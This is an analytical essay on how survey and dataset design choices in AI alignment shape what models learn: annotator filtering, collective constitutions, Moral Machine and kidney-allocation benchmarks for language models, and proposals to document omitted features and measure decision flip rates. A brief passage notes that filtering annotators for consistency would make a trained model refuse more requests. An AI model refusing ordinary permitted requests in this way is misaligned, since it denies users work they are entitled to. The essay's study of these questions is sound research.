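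The choice of source can change how a trained model behaves. Bell and colleagues produced two constitutions, or lists of written principles for training a model. They inferred one from HelpSteer2 choices alone. For the other, they drew half the principles from HelpSteer2, using the annotators' written reasons, and half from PRISM. Of 51 people who compared the lists, 41 preferred the mixed one for their own use. The team then trained a copy of a small model on each list and tested both copies on 100 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. Researchers found harmful or violent suggestions in 37% of the HelpSteer2 version's answers and 11% of the mixed version's. The two versions scored almost the same on a standard test of general knowledge (62.1% and 62.4%), so a developer who ran only that test would have missed the difference. The mixed list used both the annotators' reasons and PRISM,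 so each may account for some of the improvement.

An annotator's reasons matter because the choice alone can be misread. In one HelpSteer2 example, a user complains in nonsense words about "a flurk in my glooben". Both answers ask for clarification. The annotator preferred the longer one because they thought the shorter one was a little snarky in telling the user to rephrase the question in English. Someone who saw only the choice might infer that the annotator preferred more detail.

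People can also mean different things by the same word. When PRISM participants explained what they meant by truthfulness, some wanted claims with sources, some wanted expert consensus, and others wanted facts even if they were unpopular or politically incorrect. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale point out that these can conflict. One person may consider an answer that follows expert consensus on a disputed subject truthful while another considers it censored, and a reward model that learns one score for everyone has to favour one view.

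People also disagreed about whether an AI system should seem human. Of the 229 people who mentioned this, 57% wanted it, 33% opposed it and the rest had mixed feelings. Of those who mentioned safety restrictions, 65% were in favour and 23% against. Many people added conditions, for example that an AI should never sound human unless the user asks. Someone comparing two answers can't state such a rule, because the choice applies to only one conversation.

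When people answer in free text, researchers choose which features to count when they sort the answers. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale sorted the PRISM answers with an existing set of value categories and added two of their own, including one for seeming human. Without that category, they could not have counted one of the most divisive subjects in the data. They left out requests about brevity and language style because they were interested in broader values. Two people independently categorised a tenth of the answers and reached only moderate agreement. The answers were also short, about 40 words on average, so they show what came to mind first. Nobody asked for forgiveness or a sense of belonging, but people may still want them.

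### Throwing answers away

Developers have good reasons to discard data, since some annotators don't read the answers and some prompts make no sense. But a rule for removing bad data can also remove a point of view, leaving the dataset as if no one had asked for that view.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many ratings should not count as preferences. The wording test mentioned earlier comes from this paper and had only 15 participants, but the paper's main evidence comes from larger datasets. In PRISM, the researchers found 44 cases in which someone rated the same exchange twice, with scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers judged that 25 of the 44 cases reflected no real preference and that 14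 reflected opinions made up on the spot. They picked these cases because the scores were inconsistent, so the figures don't show how common such ratings are overall.

Their second dataset, PluriHarms, contains 100 people's ratings of how harmful various requests to an AI system are. Removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests. The more consistent half of annotators also gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average, so filtering for consistency makes the dataset stricter. A model trained on the filtered ratings would probably refuse more requests.

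Whether that is an improvement depends on what the filter removes. Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency by how much a person's ratings varied among requests on the same theme, compared with that person's ratings in general. By that measure, someone who carefully separates mild questions about self-harm from dangerous ones may look less consistent than someone who rates them all at 90. The researchers say it is still an open question whether such filtering produces better reward models. Until that is known, a developer who filters annotators this way should treat the shift towards strictness as a choice about values.

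Developers also often remove items that divide annotators, or give them less weight. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues did this deliberately in the ETHICS dataset, an early test of whether language models could predict widely shared moral judgments, which they described in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2021). Each scenario needed a correct label, so they dropped those on which annotators disagreed too much. This makes sense for testing whether a model knows that stealing from a friend is wrong. But a high score doesn't show how a model handles abortion or assisted dying, and training on the same data would teach it that moral questions have agreed answers.

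Votes can filter out contested views too. In 2023 Anthropic published an experiment in which members of the US public proposed principles for a language model and voted on a selection of one another's proposals. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes how the team turned the results into a constitution and trained a model on it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) notes that this amounts to majority rule. Principles that most participants chose govern the model in every conversation, even with users who reject them. A principle that mattered a lot to a fifth of the participants and little to the rest would not have been included. Participants had much more influence over the content than a survey with fixed answers would have given them, because they wrote the proposals, but the team still had to decide how much agreement a principle needed.

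In 2025, OpenAI ran a survey to look for disagreements with its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. It had already run pilot studies, reported early that year, in which around 1,000 people reviewed its models' behaviour and proposed rules. For the survey, OpenAI chose prompts on value-laden subjects and had participants rank ready-made answers. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that more than 1,000 people worldwide took part and that they largely agreed with the Model Spec.

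OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes. It adopted some, deferred others and set the rest aside for reasons of principle or feasibility, according to Longterm Wiki, a reference site that keeps a copy of the report. This is more open than filtering out contested answers before anyone sees them, and OpenAI also released the data, so outsiders can look for disagreements it missed. But the company still made the final decision on each proposal. It also chose the prompts, so it could learn from the survey that people disliked a rule the prompts touched on, but was much less likely to learn that the document lacked a rule on some other subject.

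### The Moral Machine as a test for language models

A feature list can outlive the study it was made for. Researchers now give language models the Moral Machine's dilemmas as text, estimate the models' average marginal component effects for the nine factors, and compare them with the human effects published in 2018. The usual score is the straight-line distance between the two lists:

D = √[(m₁ − h₁)² + (m₂ − h₂)² + … + (m₉ − h₉)²]

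Here m₁ to m₉ are the model's effects and h₁ to h₉ are the human ones. A lower distance counts as better alignment with people. In *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025) presented 10,000 scenarios to three models. GPT-4o was closest to the human results, with a distance of 0.852, followed by GPT-3.5 at 1.015 and Llama 2 at 1.225.

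Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, applied the same score to 75 model configurations, the largest with nearly 4,000 times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as the smallest. Distance from the human results fell as models grew, roughly in proportion to the number of parameters to the power −0.10. At that rate, a tenfold increase in parameters cuts the distance by about 21%, and halving it takes about 1,000 times as many. Size accounted for half of the variation between models. Models that reason at length before answering also came closer to the human results, and the difference was greater among smaller models.

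The trend is real, but it shows better moral judgment only if the nine human effects are the right target. The human effect for age is 0.49, so a model that ignored age would be at least 0.49 from the human results even if it matched them on the other eight factors. Yet about 80% of people in Bigman and Gray's survey wanted cars to treat children and elderly people equally when given that option. A model that followed their view would look less aligned with humans than one that followed the forced choices. A model also scores better for matching the visitors' preference for executives over homeless people, though Awad and colleagues never proposed that preference as a standard.

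Takemoto argues that the Moral Machine suits questions with no agreed answer because it measures the strength of people's preferences instead of labelling one answer correct. That is an advantage over datasets like ETHICS, but the Moral Machine's nine averages preserve very little of the disagreement. If half the visitors strongly favoured passengers and half strongly favoured pedestrians, the average effect would be zero, the same as if nobody cared.

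The scoring also leaves out refusals. Takemoto, like Kim and colleagues, records how often a model gives a valid answer, meaning a clear choice between the two outcomes. A reply that the lives count equally lowers that rate but is not used to calculate the nine effects. Kim and colleagues chose their three models partly because those models rarely refused.

A single model's distance from human answers depends on the prompt. When Kim and colleagues told GPT-4o that it was a progressive person, its preference for high-status characters reversed. Its distance from progressive visitors' answers was 1.160, larger than its distance of 0.852 from all visitors' answers without that instruction. Political views made little difference to the human visitors' answers.

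Takemoto acknowledges that the human data come mostly from Western countries and that the score measures closeness to those data, not to a universal moral standard. But the paper also concludes that larger models offer "improved reliability" where ethical failures would have serious consequences. The results can't support that conclusion, because they show only that, on nine factors, larger models come closer to what visitors to one website chose when they had to choose.

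### Kidney surveys put to chatbots

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025), presented at the 2026 ACM conference on fairness, accountability and transparency (FAccT), did something similar with kidney surveys. The researchers took scenarios from three earlier studies, led by Freedman, McElfresh and Boerstler, and put them to nine language models from 2024 and 2025, all since overtaken by newer ones. They could compare the models' answers with existing human ones without running a new survey, but they also used the features the earlier teams had chosen.

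The first test used 14 pairs of patients described by age, drinking and number of dependents. Most models favoured younger patients and lighter drinkers, as people did, but they differed on dependents. Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured patients with fewer dependents. GPT-4o and two DeepSeek models favoured those with more when nothing else differed, but their choices no longer matched people's when age and drinking also differed.

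The second test used Freedman and colleagues' eight patients, who differ in age, drinking and general health. People put age ahead of drinking, while many of the models did the reverse. The DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient. Hosseini says in a Pennsylvania State University news article, *Who gets the kidney?* (Fetzer, 2026), that chatbots "fixate on a single factor, like drinking habits". But with only three features, the test can't show whether they would do the same with a fuller description. It also can't show one of the largest differences between the models and people, their disagreement about dependents, because Freedman and colleagues had cut that feature from their list.

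The models' answers also varied much less than people's. In the first test, people gave the less common answer 17.31% of the time. Eight of the models, each asked the full set of questions 60 times, did so between 0.24% and 6.19% of the time. The comparison is a little unfair, because a group of people can disagree even if each of them is perfectly consistent. Dickerson and colleagues reply that a hospital or company would use one model for many decisions, so its answers would stand in for a whole population's. This is a fair reason to worry about a model that always gives the majority answer, but it doesn't mean that each model should answer at random in the same proportions as people.

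When the researchers added the option to flip a coin, people used it across most of the scenarios, but the models rarely did. The researchers tried other wordings, including "I need more information", but the models seldom chose that either, even though the scenarios gave only three facts about each patient. A model may not detect that an important fact is missing, which may be the most worrying result for anyone who plans to ask a chatbot for moral advice.

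Dickerson and colleagues then tried fine-tuning, or further training, on answers from McElfresh and colleagues' larger survey. They trained four models on 30 answers from each of 132 people and tested them on 10 more from each. The best model's accuracy at predicting forced choices rose from 58% to 77%, about the same as a simple decision tree trained on the same data. The models also learned to flip coins, but often did so in the wrong cases. More than 60% of their flips came where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped. The training data included the respondents' answers about age, drinking and dependents, but no reasons for being undecided.

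### Why keep a fixed list?

Researchers have a good reason to reuse old features. If every team writes its own scenarios, nobody can tell whether one model did better than another because of the model or the questions. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) make this case for a shared benchmark in *SimBench*, complaining of "a patchwork of incomparable results". They combined 20 datasets, including the Moral Machine, and tested how well 45 models could predict how a group of people would answer. The best model scored 40.80 on a scale where 100 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than assuming that every answer is equally popular.

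SimBench avoids some of the problems with the distance score. Models predict how answers are divided within a group, so they can get credit for recognising disagreement. This mattered because training models to follow instructions improved their predictions on questions where people mostly agreed but worsened them on divisive ones. Hu and colleagues also list the datasets they considered and rejected, a step towards the documentation such collections need. But they accepted only self-contained questions with multiple-choice or ordered answers, so the benchmark can't test whether a model understands what people say in their own words.

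Researchers have a strong reason to keep the Moral Machine's questions for tracking models over time, because it keeps the results comparable, just as economists keep an old price index running after shopping habits change. But comparability does little to justify calling the result "human alignment". A researcher can keep the nine effects as a fixed core and score new questions alongside them. Reporting each effect separately would let readers see whether a model lost points for ignoring age or for preferring pets to people. If some of the new questions let a model answer that two lives count equally, the researcher can see whether the models that rank highest on the old list also best match what people say when they have that option.

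## Recording what was left out and testing whether it matters

According to *Participatory Moral AI Is Not Neutral* (August 2026), a developer decides which features to put to a vote, which people to ask and how to frame the question before anyone votes on a moral dilemma. The paper is about AI systems that apply the pooled votes at scale, so one decision about the feature list can affect every case the system handles, and people who see only the finished policy can't tell that anyone made that decision.

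Developers can write these choices down and test how much the results depend on them.

### What the usual forms cover

Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues proposed in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018) that every dataset come with a document like the datasheet for an electronic component, which describes how the part behaves and what to use it for. They want dataset creators to read all the questions in the datasheet before collecting any data, while they can still change their plans. They oppose automating the answers because creators would then not have to think about them.

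"Datasheets for Datasets" comes closest to covering omitted features with the question "Is any information missing from individual instances?" An instance is one entry in the dataset, such as one respondent's choice between two patients. The instructions for this question exclude "intentionally removed information", so a designer would report that some profiles were missing an age but would have no reason to report a decision to leave out whether patients had dependents.

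They also ask whether the dataset is a sample from a larger set and, if the sample is unrepresentative, why. In a table with scenarios as rows and features as columns, this question is about missing rows. None of their questions about a dataset's purpose, composition or collection is about missing columns.

*Whose Ground Truth?* (2021) notes that Bender and Friedman also proposed a form in 2018, the data statement, for datasets of human language. The paper presented an early version of another form, for datasets built from crowd workers' judgments, which Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues published in full in *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022). This second form comes closer to what a moral survey needs. It asks for the exact instructions, how the developers chose the wording and what they assumed about annotators. It also asks whether some perspectives would be "harmful to include" and how the developers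 screened them out. But that question is about people whose views the developers don't want, not facts they decided not to show. A kidney researcher could answer every question truthfully without revealing that anyone had thought about dependents.

Díaz and colleagues fill in the form for an imaginary team that wants to label 20,000 tweets for toxicity. The annotators see each tweet without the rest of the conversation, and the team expects them to guess at the context. A record of omissions should include this, but the team mentions it only in an answer about subjectivity and gives no reason for hiding the conversation. The team also tries several wordings and keeps the one that people find least confusing. That is sensible, but wording that is unlikely to confuse people can still push them towards an answer, as when a question makes them save either a man or a woman.

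*Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) found that datasheets already cover some security information and that a few extra questions would cover the rest. Datasheets for moral surveys would need only one more question: "Which features did you consider and leave out, why, and who decided?"

### Writing it down at the time

Outsiders can rarely reconstruct the answers later. *MT-Adapted Datasheets for Datasets* (2020) shortened the form for machine translation datasets so that experts who had not created a dataset could fill it in. It dropped the questions about who collected the data, how much they earned and how long the work took, because published datasets rarely include this information. It also dropped all the questions about cleaning and labelling, which these experts could answer only if the creators had published the details.

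If outsiders can't find out who collected the data, they are unlikely to learn which features the designers considered and rejected. Even a partial answer about race in the Moral Machine came only after a journalist asked at a seminar.

*AI Data Development* (2025) offers a way to score how complete documentation is, giving each item 1 if it is clear, 0 if vague and −1 if absent. If omitted features were an item, Freedman and colleagues' kidney study would score 1 for dependents, and the main Moral Machine article would score −1 for race. A terrible reason, clearly stated, would also score 1, so a high score doesn't show that the choice to omit a feature was good.

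### A record of exclusions for a kidney survey

A record of exclusions is a written account of the features that designers considered and left out, with the reason and the person who decided. Suppose a hospital surveys the public about kidney patients. Respondents see each patient's age, years on the waiting list, expected years of life with the new kidney, past drinking and whether the patient has a job. The hospital's rule will use all of these except drinking. Its record might look like this:

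| Omitted feature | Kind of omission | Reason | Who decided | Likely proxy | Planned test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | The survey never mentions it | The hospital will not use race, and asking could distress respondents | Ethics committee | Years on the waiting list, which the old kidney-function formula shortened for many Black patients | Run the rule on past records and compare similar Black and white patients, after restoring lost waiting time |
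| Dependent children | The survey never mentions them | Five facts seemed enough, and staff disagreed about fairness to childless patients | Lead researcher | Age | Tell a random third of respondents which patients have children |
| Past alcohol use | Respondents see it, but the model leaves it out | Hospital records of drinking are unreliable | Data analyst | Expected years of life | Refit with drinking included and compare the other weights |
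| Ability to pay | Respondents read that insurance covers both patients | The hospital treats patients regardless of income | Hospital board | Having a job | Remove the statement about insurance for a random third and compare the weight for having a job |

Someone who reads this record can challenge the decisions in it. Lack of space is a poor reason for leaving out children when the designer found room for jobs. The decision about alcohol, which a data analyst made alone, has a moral effect even though it looks technical. If the heavy drinkers in the survey also had fewer expected years of life, the fitted weight for life expectancy will include some of the respondents' disapproval of drinking. A patient who never drank heavily but has a short life expectancy for some other reason would then lose points because of that disapproval.

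The record should also state in advance what test result would change each decision to leave a feature out. For example, the hospital might promise to add dependent children as a feature if doing so would change more than 5% of its decisions. Without a threshold, the lead researcher can call any result small.

### Finding features nobody thought of

A record can list only the features that somebody considered. To find others, researchers can ask respondents after the comparisons, "What else would you have wanted to know about these patients?" They should ask this before suggesting any features, and then go through a list of further ones, as Keswani and colleagues did in their interviews. The list helps because people forget features, as most people in the first ventilator survey forgot to mention pregnancy.

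Paid online workers may hesitate to say that a survey lacks something. Díaz and colleagues cite research in which annotators assumed that the people who set the task knew more than they did, and tried to judge from those people's point of view instead of resolving ambiguities themselves. In another study they cite, 94% of crowd workers had done work that was rejected or unpaid, which may discourage them from criticising a survey. Researchers can promise that payment doesn't depend on the answer, but they should still treat a lack of suggestions as weak evidence that the list is complete.

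Respondents' reasons for individual choices can also help. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026), people compared the overall outcomes of ways to allocate hearts and explained their choices in their own words. The researchers used these explanations to test a linear score against methods based on large language models. None of those methods predicted held-out choices better than the linear score.

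This is good evidence that a linear score was adequate for the facts people saw, but weaker evidence that those were the right facts. If a fact never varies in the comparisons, including it can't improve a model's predictions of them, even if people care about it. The same caution applies to the study's main result, that the new allocation policy achieved 95% of the best score possible with hindsight, while current US policy achieved 66%. Those scores come from the survey, so neither percentage reflects anything the survey left out.

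### Counting the decisions that flip

Once researchers have a candidate feature, they can show it to a random part of the sample. Chance decides who sees it, so the groups should otherwise be alike. The researchers then fit a rule to each group's answers and apply both rules to the same cases. The flip rate is the share of cases in which the two rules favour different patients:

flip rate = cases with different winners / all cases

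Take the invented respondents from the earlier example, whose fitted weight for being younger doubles when a survey doesn't mention children. Suppose they also give a weight of 0.8 to a long wait, and infer nothing about children from it. The two versions of the survey then produce these rules:

- **Without children:** 1.0 for being younger, 0.8 for a long wait
- **With children:** 0.5 for being younger, 0.8 for a long wait, 1.0 for having children

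The hospital tests both on 200 past cases, each with one younger and one older patient. In half the cases, the two patients waited equally long. In the other half, only the older patient had a long wait. As the respondents would guess, 60% of the younger patients and 10% of the older ones have children.

| Long wait | Who has children | Cases | Winner without children in the rule | Winner with children in the rule | Flips |
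|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both or neither | Only the younger | 54 | Younger | Younger | 0 |
| Both or neither | Both or neither | 42 | Younger | Younger | 0 |
| Both or neither | Only the older | 4 | Younger | Older | 4 |
| Only the older | Only the younger | 54 | Younger | Younger | 0 |
| Only the older | Both or neither | 42 | Younger | Older | 42 |
| Only the older | Only the older | 4 | Younger | Older | 4 |

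The winner changes in 50 of the 200 cases, a flip rate of 25%. The older patient has children and the younger one has none in only eight of those 50. In the other 42, the patients don't differ on children, and the decision flips because the rule that leaves out children gives too much weight to youth. A researcher who checked only how the rule treats parents would miss most of the changed decisions.

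All 50 flips also go in the same direction, so the errors don't cancel out. Leaving children off the list denies a kidney to 50 older patients and no younger ones. Researchers should report who loses out as well as how many decisions change.

The flip rate depends heavily on the cases. It would be 4% if the two patients always had equal waits, and 46% if only the older patient ever had a long wait. The hospital should therefore use cases like those it expects to face. Where no records exist, researchers can invent cases. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026), which reuses the Moral Machine data, represents each country by a list of 24 weights. It generates 10,000 random dilemmas and calculates which outcome each country's weights and each candidate policy would select. Researchers could compare two versions of a survey in the same way.

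There is also a shortcut for linear rules. If the differences between the options are equally likely to point in any direction, the flip rate depends only on the angle θ between the two lists of weights, u and v:

flip rate = θ / 180°, where cos θ = (u·v) / (|u| |v|)

For the rules above, u is (1.0, 0.8, 0) and v is (0.5, 0.8, 1.0). The angle between them is about 50°, which gives a flip rate of 28%. This happens to be close to the 25% from the hospital's cases, but real patients rarely vary so evenly, as the 4% and 46% show.

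A low flip rate can also hide a serious omission. If one case in 200 involves a pregnant patient, and leaving out pregnancy doesn't distort the other weights, the flip rate can't exceed 0.5% even if the omission changes every one of those decisions. Researchers should therefore also report the flip rate among cases where the feature differs. In the example, the decision flipped in all eight cases where only the older patient had children.

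### How many flips are just noise?

Some decisions will flip even if the new feature doesn't matter, because no two groups of people give identical answers. But the share of answers that people changed in the study by Boerstler and colleagues overestimates how many decisions will flip this way, because much of the individual inconsistency averages out when a rule pools hundreds of people's answers.

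The survey data can provide a better baseline. The researcher randomly splits people who saw the same version into two groups, fits a rule to each, counts the cases where the two rules give different answers, and repeats this many times. Suppose the rules usually disagree on 3% of cases and almost never on more than 6%. A flip rate of 25% in the real test would then be far too high to be noise, while 5% might be only noise. The random groups should be as large as the groups in the real test, because rules fitted to fewer people are noisier.

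A test can also go out of date. Keswani and colleagues studied people who answered over several sessions and found that their models' predictions got worse over time. The meaning of a feature can change too. Díaz and colleagues ask dataset developers whether any change in conditions or definitions could make the data less useful. For a kidney survey, a new formula for kidney function would be such a change, because it affects when a patient's waiting time starts. The hospital should repeat the test after a change like this, as well as when it writes a new survey.

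### Trying other reasonable designs

Adding one feature tests only one choice. For a wider test, the researcher could vary the feature list, the sample and the framing together, which are the three choices in *Participatory Moral AI Is Not Neutral*. Two reasonable versions of each would give eight surveys, and so eight fitted rules to apply to the same cases.

Testing these choices together does not require a large sample for each version. With 1,600 respondents split evenly among eight versions, each version gets only 200, but a comparison of the two feature lists can use all 1,600, with 800 on each side. Varying the choices together also shows how they interact. For example, adding children to the list might change many decisions when respondents have to pick a patient, but few when they can ask for an equal chance. A researcher who used only forced choices would not find this difference.

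If all eight rules favour the same patient, the choice of design made no difference to that case. If the rules favour different patients, the survey has not settled who should come first, and the hospital could hold a lottery or leave the decision to a committee.

Sampling choices deserve the same scrutiny as feature lists. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* excluded countries with fewer than 1,000 complete scenarios and countries whose fitted model got less than half of its own training data right, which left 137 countries. The minimum number of scenarios is reasonable, since a handful of answers isn't enough to estimate 24 weights. The accuracy requirement is riskier because it could remove evidence that the feature list is incomplete. A score below 50% is worse than guessing, so the fit may have failed, but a model can also fit badly because people in that country care about something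 that isn't among the 24 features.

Pooling answers from different contexts can also mislead. *Accounting for Context* (2026) shows that many ways of combining moral judgments violate the weak Pareto principle, which holds that if everyone prefers A to B, the group's ranking should too. The paper treats this as a version of Simpson's paradox, where a pattern that holds in every subgroup reverses in the total. In an invented survey, 100 people judge rule A and 100 others judge rule B, some with plenty of time and some in a hurry:

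| | Approval with plenty of time | Approval in a hurry | Overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 90% of 20 people | 30% of 80 people | 42% |
| Rule B | 80% of 80 people | 20% of 20 people | 68% |

Rule A is more popular in both settings, but rule B wins overall by 26 points because most of the people who judged it had plenty of time. A researcher can prevent this reversal by assigning people to settings at random, or detect it by recording the setting with every answer. *Accounting for Context* also suggests gathering richer information through structured dialogues and arguments, where people could say which circumstances they had in mind.

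Someone still has to decide which alternative designs are reasonable, and a designer who wants a reassuring result can pick eight that barely differ. It would help to let a critic of the survey choose at least one design, and to settle the whole set before anyone sees the answers.

### Who should decide what to leave out

In *From Preference Elicitation to Participatory ML*, Feffer, Skirpan and colleagues (2023) examine the shift from surveying people's preferences to letting them take part in design. After reviewing the literature and comparing several methods, they propose ten axes for evaluating how people without technical training participate. Several axes are useful because a person can have a lot of influence over one part of a project and none over another. In Freedman and colleagues' kidney study, for example, the people whose choices determined the scores had no say over the feature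 list.

Different people should make the different decisions in the hospital's record. The board should decide whether to ignore income, because it has to answer for that policy. A researcher is the best judge of how many facts respondents can take in, but that expertise doesn't extend to which facts matter morally, so patients and the public should have a say in that.

Patients may also notice omissions that others would miss. Díaz and colleagues describe a study that used Twitter images to look for signs of coming violence among young people in Chicago gangs. People with ties to the community labelled the images very differently from social work graduate students trained for the task. Someone on dialysis might similarly point out that a patient lives three hours from the nearest clinic, a detail a researcher might never think to include.

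Patients also have a stake in the choice. Older patients might want age left off the list of features, and parents might want it to include whether a patient has children. But hospitals and researchers have interests too, such as keeping a rule cheap to run or a study easy to publish. Having several groups check one another is safer than looking for a group with no stake in the result.

Bondre, writing for the Institute for Ethics in AI at the Technical University of Munich, says that developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models behind chatbots, currently lack incentives to share control with communities, and that affected communities can hardly shape a model whose makers want it to work for everyone. A kidney programme has an easier task because it serves a known group of patients. It could give a patient panel a vote on the feature list, or at least the right to demand a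 test. If the panel can only comment, the lead researcher can leave the list unchanged whatever its members say.

### Can a record make a bad choice look respectable?

A developer can document every exclusion and publish the form without changing anything. Readers may then trust the system more than they should because the paperwork looks thorough.

*The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) shows that disclosing a study's limits does little on its own to fix them. It describes a system that uses human feedback to teach a self-driving car to make moral choices. All of the feedback came from two people at a college, whom the researchers picked because they had never formally studied Kantian or utilitarian ethics. The paper acknowledges that its findings are only about what "these two raters preferred", but two people still aren't a reasonable sample. It also states that the software blocks braking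 and accelerating, so the car can only keep going or swerve left or right.

Gebru and colleagues say that a datasheet may contain enough information to show that a dataset doesn't measure what it should, though it isn't meant to show that the dataset does. This is the best reply to the objection. A reader of *The Ethical Decision Head* can dismiss any broad claim about human values because the paper gives the number of raters. If the paper had mentioned only "human feedback", readers might have assumed there were hundreds of raters.

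Records that contain only reasons are easier to abuse, because almost anyone can think of a reason. A test with a published threshold is harder to get around. If the hospital has promised to add dependent children when the flip rate reaches 5%, and the measured rate is 25%, the hospital must either add them or explain publicly why it broke its promise.

An exclusion with a high flip rate might still have a good explanation, because the flip rate measures how much the exclusion matters, not whether it is right. In a prejudiced population, adding race to a survey could flip a large share of decisions, but the hospital should still keep race out of its rule. The high flip rate would be a reason to look harder for proxies for race.

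## Do the data describe a culture?

A flip test can show how much a survey's results depend on its feature list, but claims about whole cultures need more evidence. Some of the boldest of these claims rest on data from the Moral Machine. Awad and colleagues used the data to sort countries into three "moral clusters", and other researchers now use the country results to check whether AI systems fit local values.

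A country's results describe its culture only if the visitors represent the country and the questions mean the same thing there as elsewhere. The nine features must also cover what people there care about, and the answers must predict judgments people make outside the survey.

### How the team grouped countries

The team worked out each visitor's country from the internet address of their device and kept the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents. The smallest group had 101 people and the largest 448,125. For each country, they estimated the nine average marginal component effects and standardised them:

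z = (country's effect − average across countries) / standard deviation across countries

Starting with individual countries, an algorithm then repeatedly merged the most similar groups, which produced three large clusters. The Western one contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern one includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern one combines most of Latin America with France and some territories that France once ruled. Visitors from the Southern cluster had the strongest preference for sparing the young, and those from the Eastern cluster had the weakest. Southern visitors also had a stronger preference than the others for sparing women, and a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets.

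Standardising involves a choice about what matters. The effect for staying on course varied by only about 0.1 across countries, while the effect for sparing humans over pets varied by about 0.4. Standardising gives the two features equal weight, so a small disagreement about swerving can separate two countries as much as a large one about sparing humans over pets.

To test the grouping, Awad and colleagues split the countries into nine clusters and compared these with the nine groups on the Inglehart–Welzel map, an established map of the world's cultures. If each cluster is named after its most common cultural group, 59% of countries get the right name. That is far better than random grouping, but some of the results are odd. Brazil was grouped with Poland, Russia and Kazakhstan, while Vietnam and Tunisia were grouped with the United States and the United Kingdom.

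### Who answered

The site's optional demographic survey was answered by 492,921 people. About 70% were men, and most were in their twenties or thirties and had been to college. In *Does AI Ethics Need to be More Inclusive?*, Lin lists Yemen, Ethiopia and Namibia among the missing countries. Lin also warns that a car that favours children could conflict with the values of cultures that give more weight to their elders.

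Awad and colleagues checked how much the skew mattered in the United States. They divided the population into 300 groups by age, sex, income and education, and reweighted the visitors to match census data. Twenty groups, which together made up less than 4% of the population, had no visitors. After reweighting, the direction and order of the effects stayed the same, except for the small preference for pedestrians over passengers. They also found similar effects when they used only each person's first complete session, or only people who took the demographic survey.

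Worldwide, men and women, richer and poorer visitors, and religious and non-religious visitors all leaned the same way on all nine features. This is good evidence that a sample with more women or more older people would still spare the young on average. It is weaker evidence about the differences between countries, because these are mostly differences of degree, which a change in who visits the site could produce. Reweighting also assumes that a 60-year-old woman who plays the Moral Machine judges like one who has never heard of it. The team did not repeat the reweighting for the other 129 countries.

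One of the country findings may reflect who visited the site. Visitors from countries with more income inequality favoured high-status characters more strongly, with a correlation of 0.41 across 98 countries. In the main article, Awad and colleagues suggest that living with inequality shapes people's moral preferences. In the supplement, they offer another explanation, that high-status people are over-represented among visitors, especially in unequal countries.

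Chance also matters in the smallest country samples, which may contain only about 200 decisions about age. Suppose visitors from one of these countries spare the young three times in four, which is an effect of 0.5. The 95% margin of error is then about ±0.12, while most countries' effects for age lie between roughly 0.4 and 0.6. The data therefore can't reliably show whether the country ranks near the top or the bottom.

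Bigman and Gray put forced choices to roughly representative samples in the United States and Britain, and the answers closely matched the site's. This supports the general pattern in those two countries, but both are in the Western cluster, so the result doesn't test the differences between clusters.

Awad and colleagues argue that their visitors at least resemble the internet-connected, tech-savvy people who are likely to use driverless cars first. A carmaker might reasonably want to study those people, but they are only part of any country's population.

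### What a correlation of 0.49 can establish

The team's main defence is that the country results are consistent with other evidence about culture. They calculated the distance between each country's nine effects and those of the United States, then compared these distances with a measure of cultural distance based on the World Values Survey. Countries that differ more from the United States in the values survey also tend to differ more from it in the Moral Machine. Across 72 countries the rank correlation was 0.49, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly and 0 means they are unrelated.

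That would be hard to explain if visitors had clicked at random, or if internet users everywhere shared one culture. But cultural and geographic distance together accounted for only 18% of the variation in Moral Machine distance among 65 countries.

The comparison also measures each country's distance only from the United States. If visitors from one country spare the young much more often than Americans do, and visitors from another do so much less often, the two countries can be equally far from the United States and even farther from each other.

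The correlation also can't show that people everywhere understood the questions in the same way. Misunderstanding could even help produce it. If people from more distant cultures are more likely to read a picture differently from Americans, their answers will differ more from American answers, and the correlation will rise even if they share Americans' values.

Genetic distance from the United States, calculated from genes that don't affect behaviour, had an even higher correlation with Moral Machine distance (0.58). Awad and colleagues treat it as a sign of common ancestry, and so of culture passed down through generations. That is plausible, but the result also shows that a high correlation isn't enough to establish what makes countries differ.

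The other measures also have gaps. Visitors from countries that score higher on an index of individualism were more inclined to spare the larger group (a correlation of 0.50), but the index is based largely on surveys of IBM employees. Both samples may over-represent educated people who are comfortable with technology.

### Do the questions mean the same thing everywhere?

Awad and colleagues found that respondents from poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of illegal crossing, presumably because they see rules broken more often. The results show this as a weaker preference for sparing the lawful, but it may reflect a difference in what a red signal means. Suppose people in two countries care equally about obeying the law, but in one of them pedestrians routinely cross on red because drivers ignore the signals too. Crossing on red is weaker evidence of bad behaviour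 there, so people have less reason to hold it against someone.

*Measurement invariance* is the condition that rules this out. It holds if people with equally strong values give the same answers on average, wherever they live. Psychologists usually test it with several questions about each value, and model the answer to each question as:

answer = starting point + slope × strength of the value + noise

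The weakest level, configural invariance, requires only that the same questions group together in every country. Metric invariance also requires equal slopes, and scalar invariance adds equal starting points. Without scalar invariance, a difference between two countries' averages may not reflect a difference in values.

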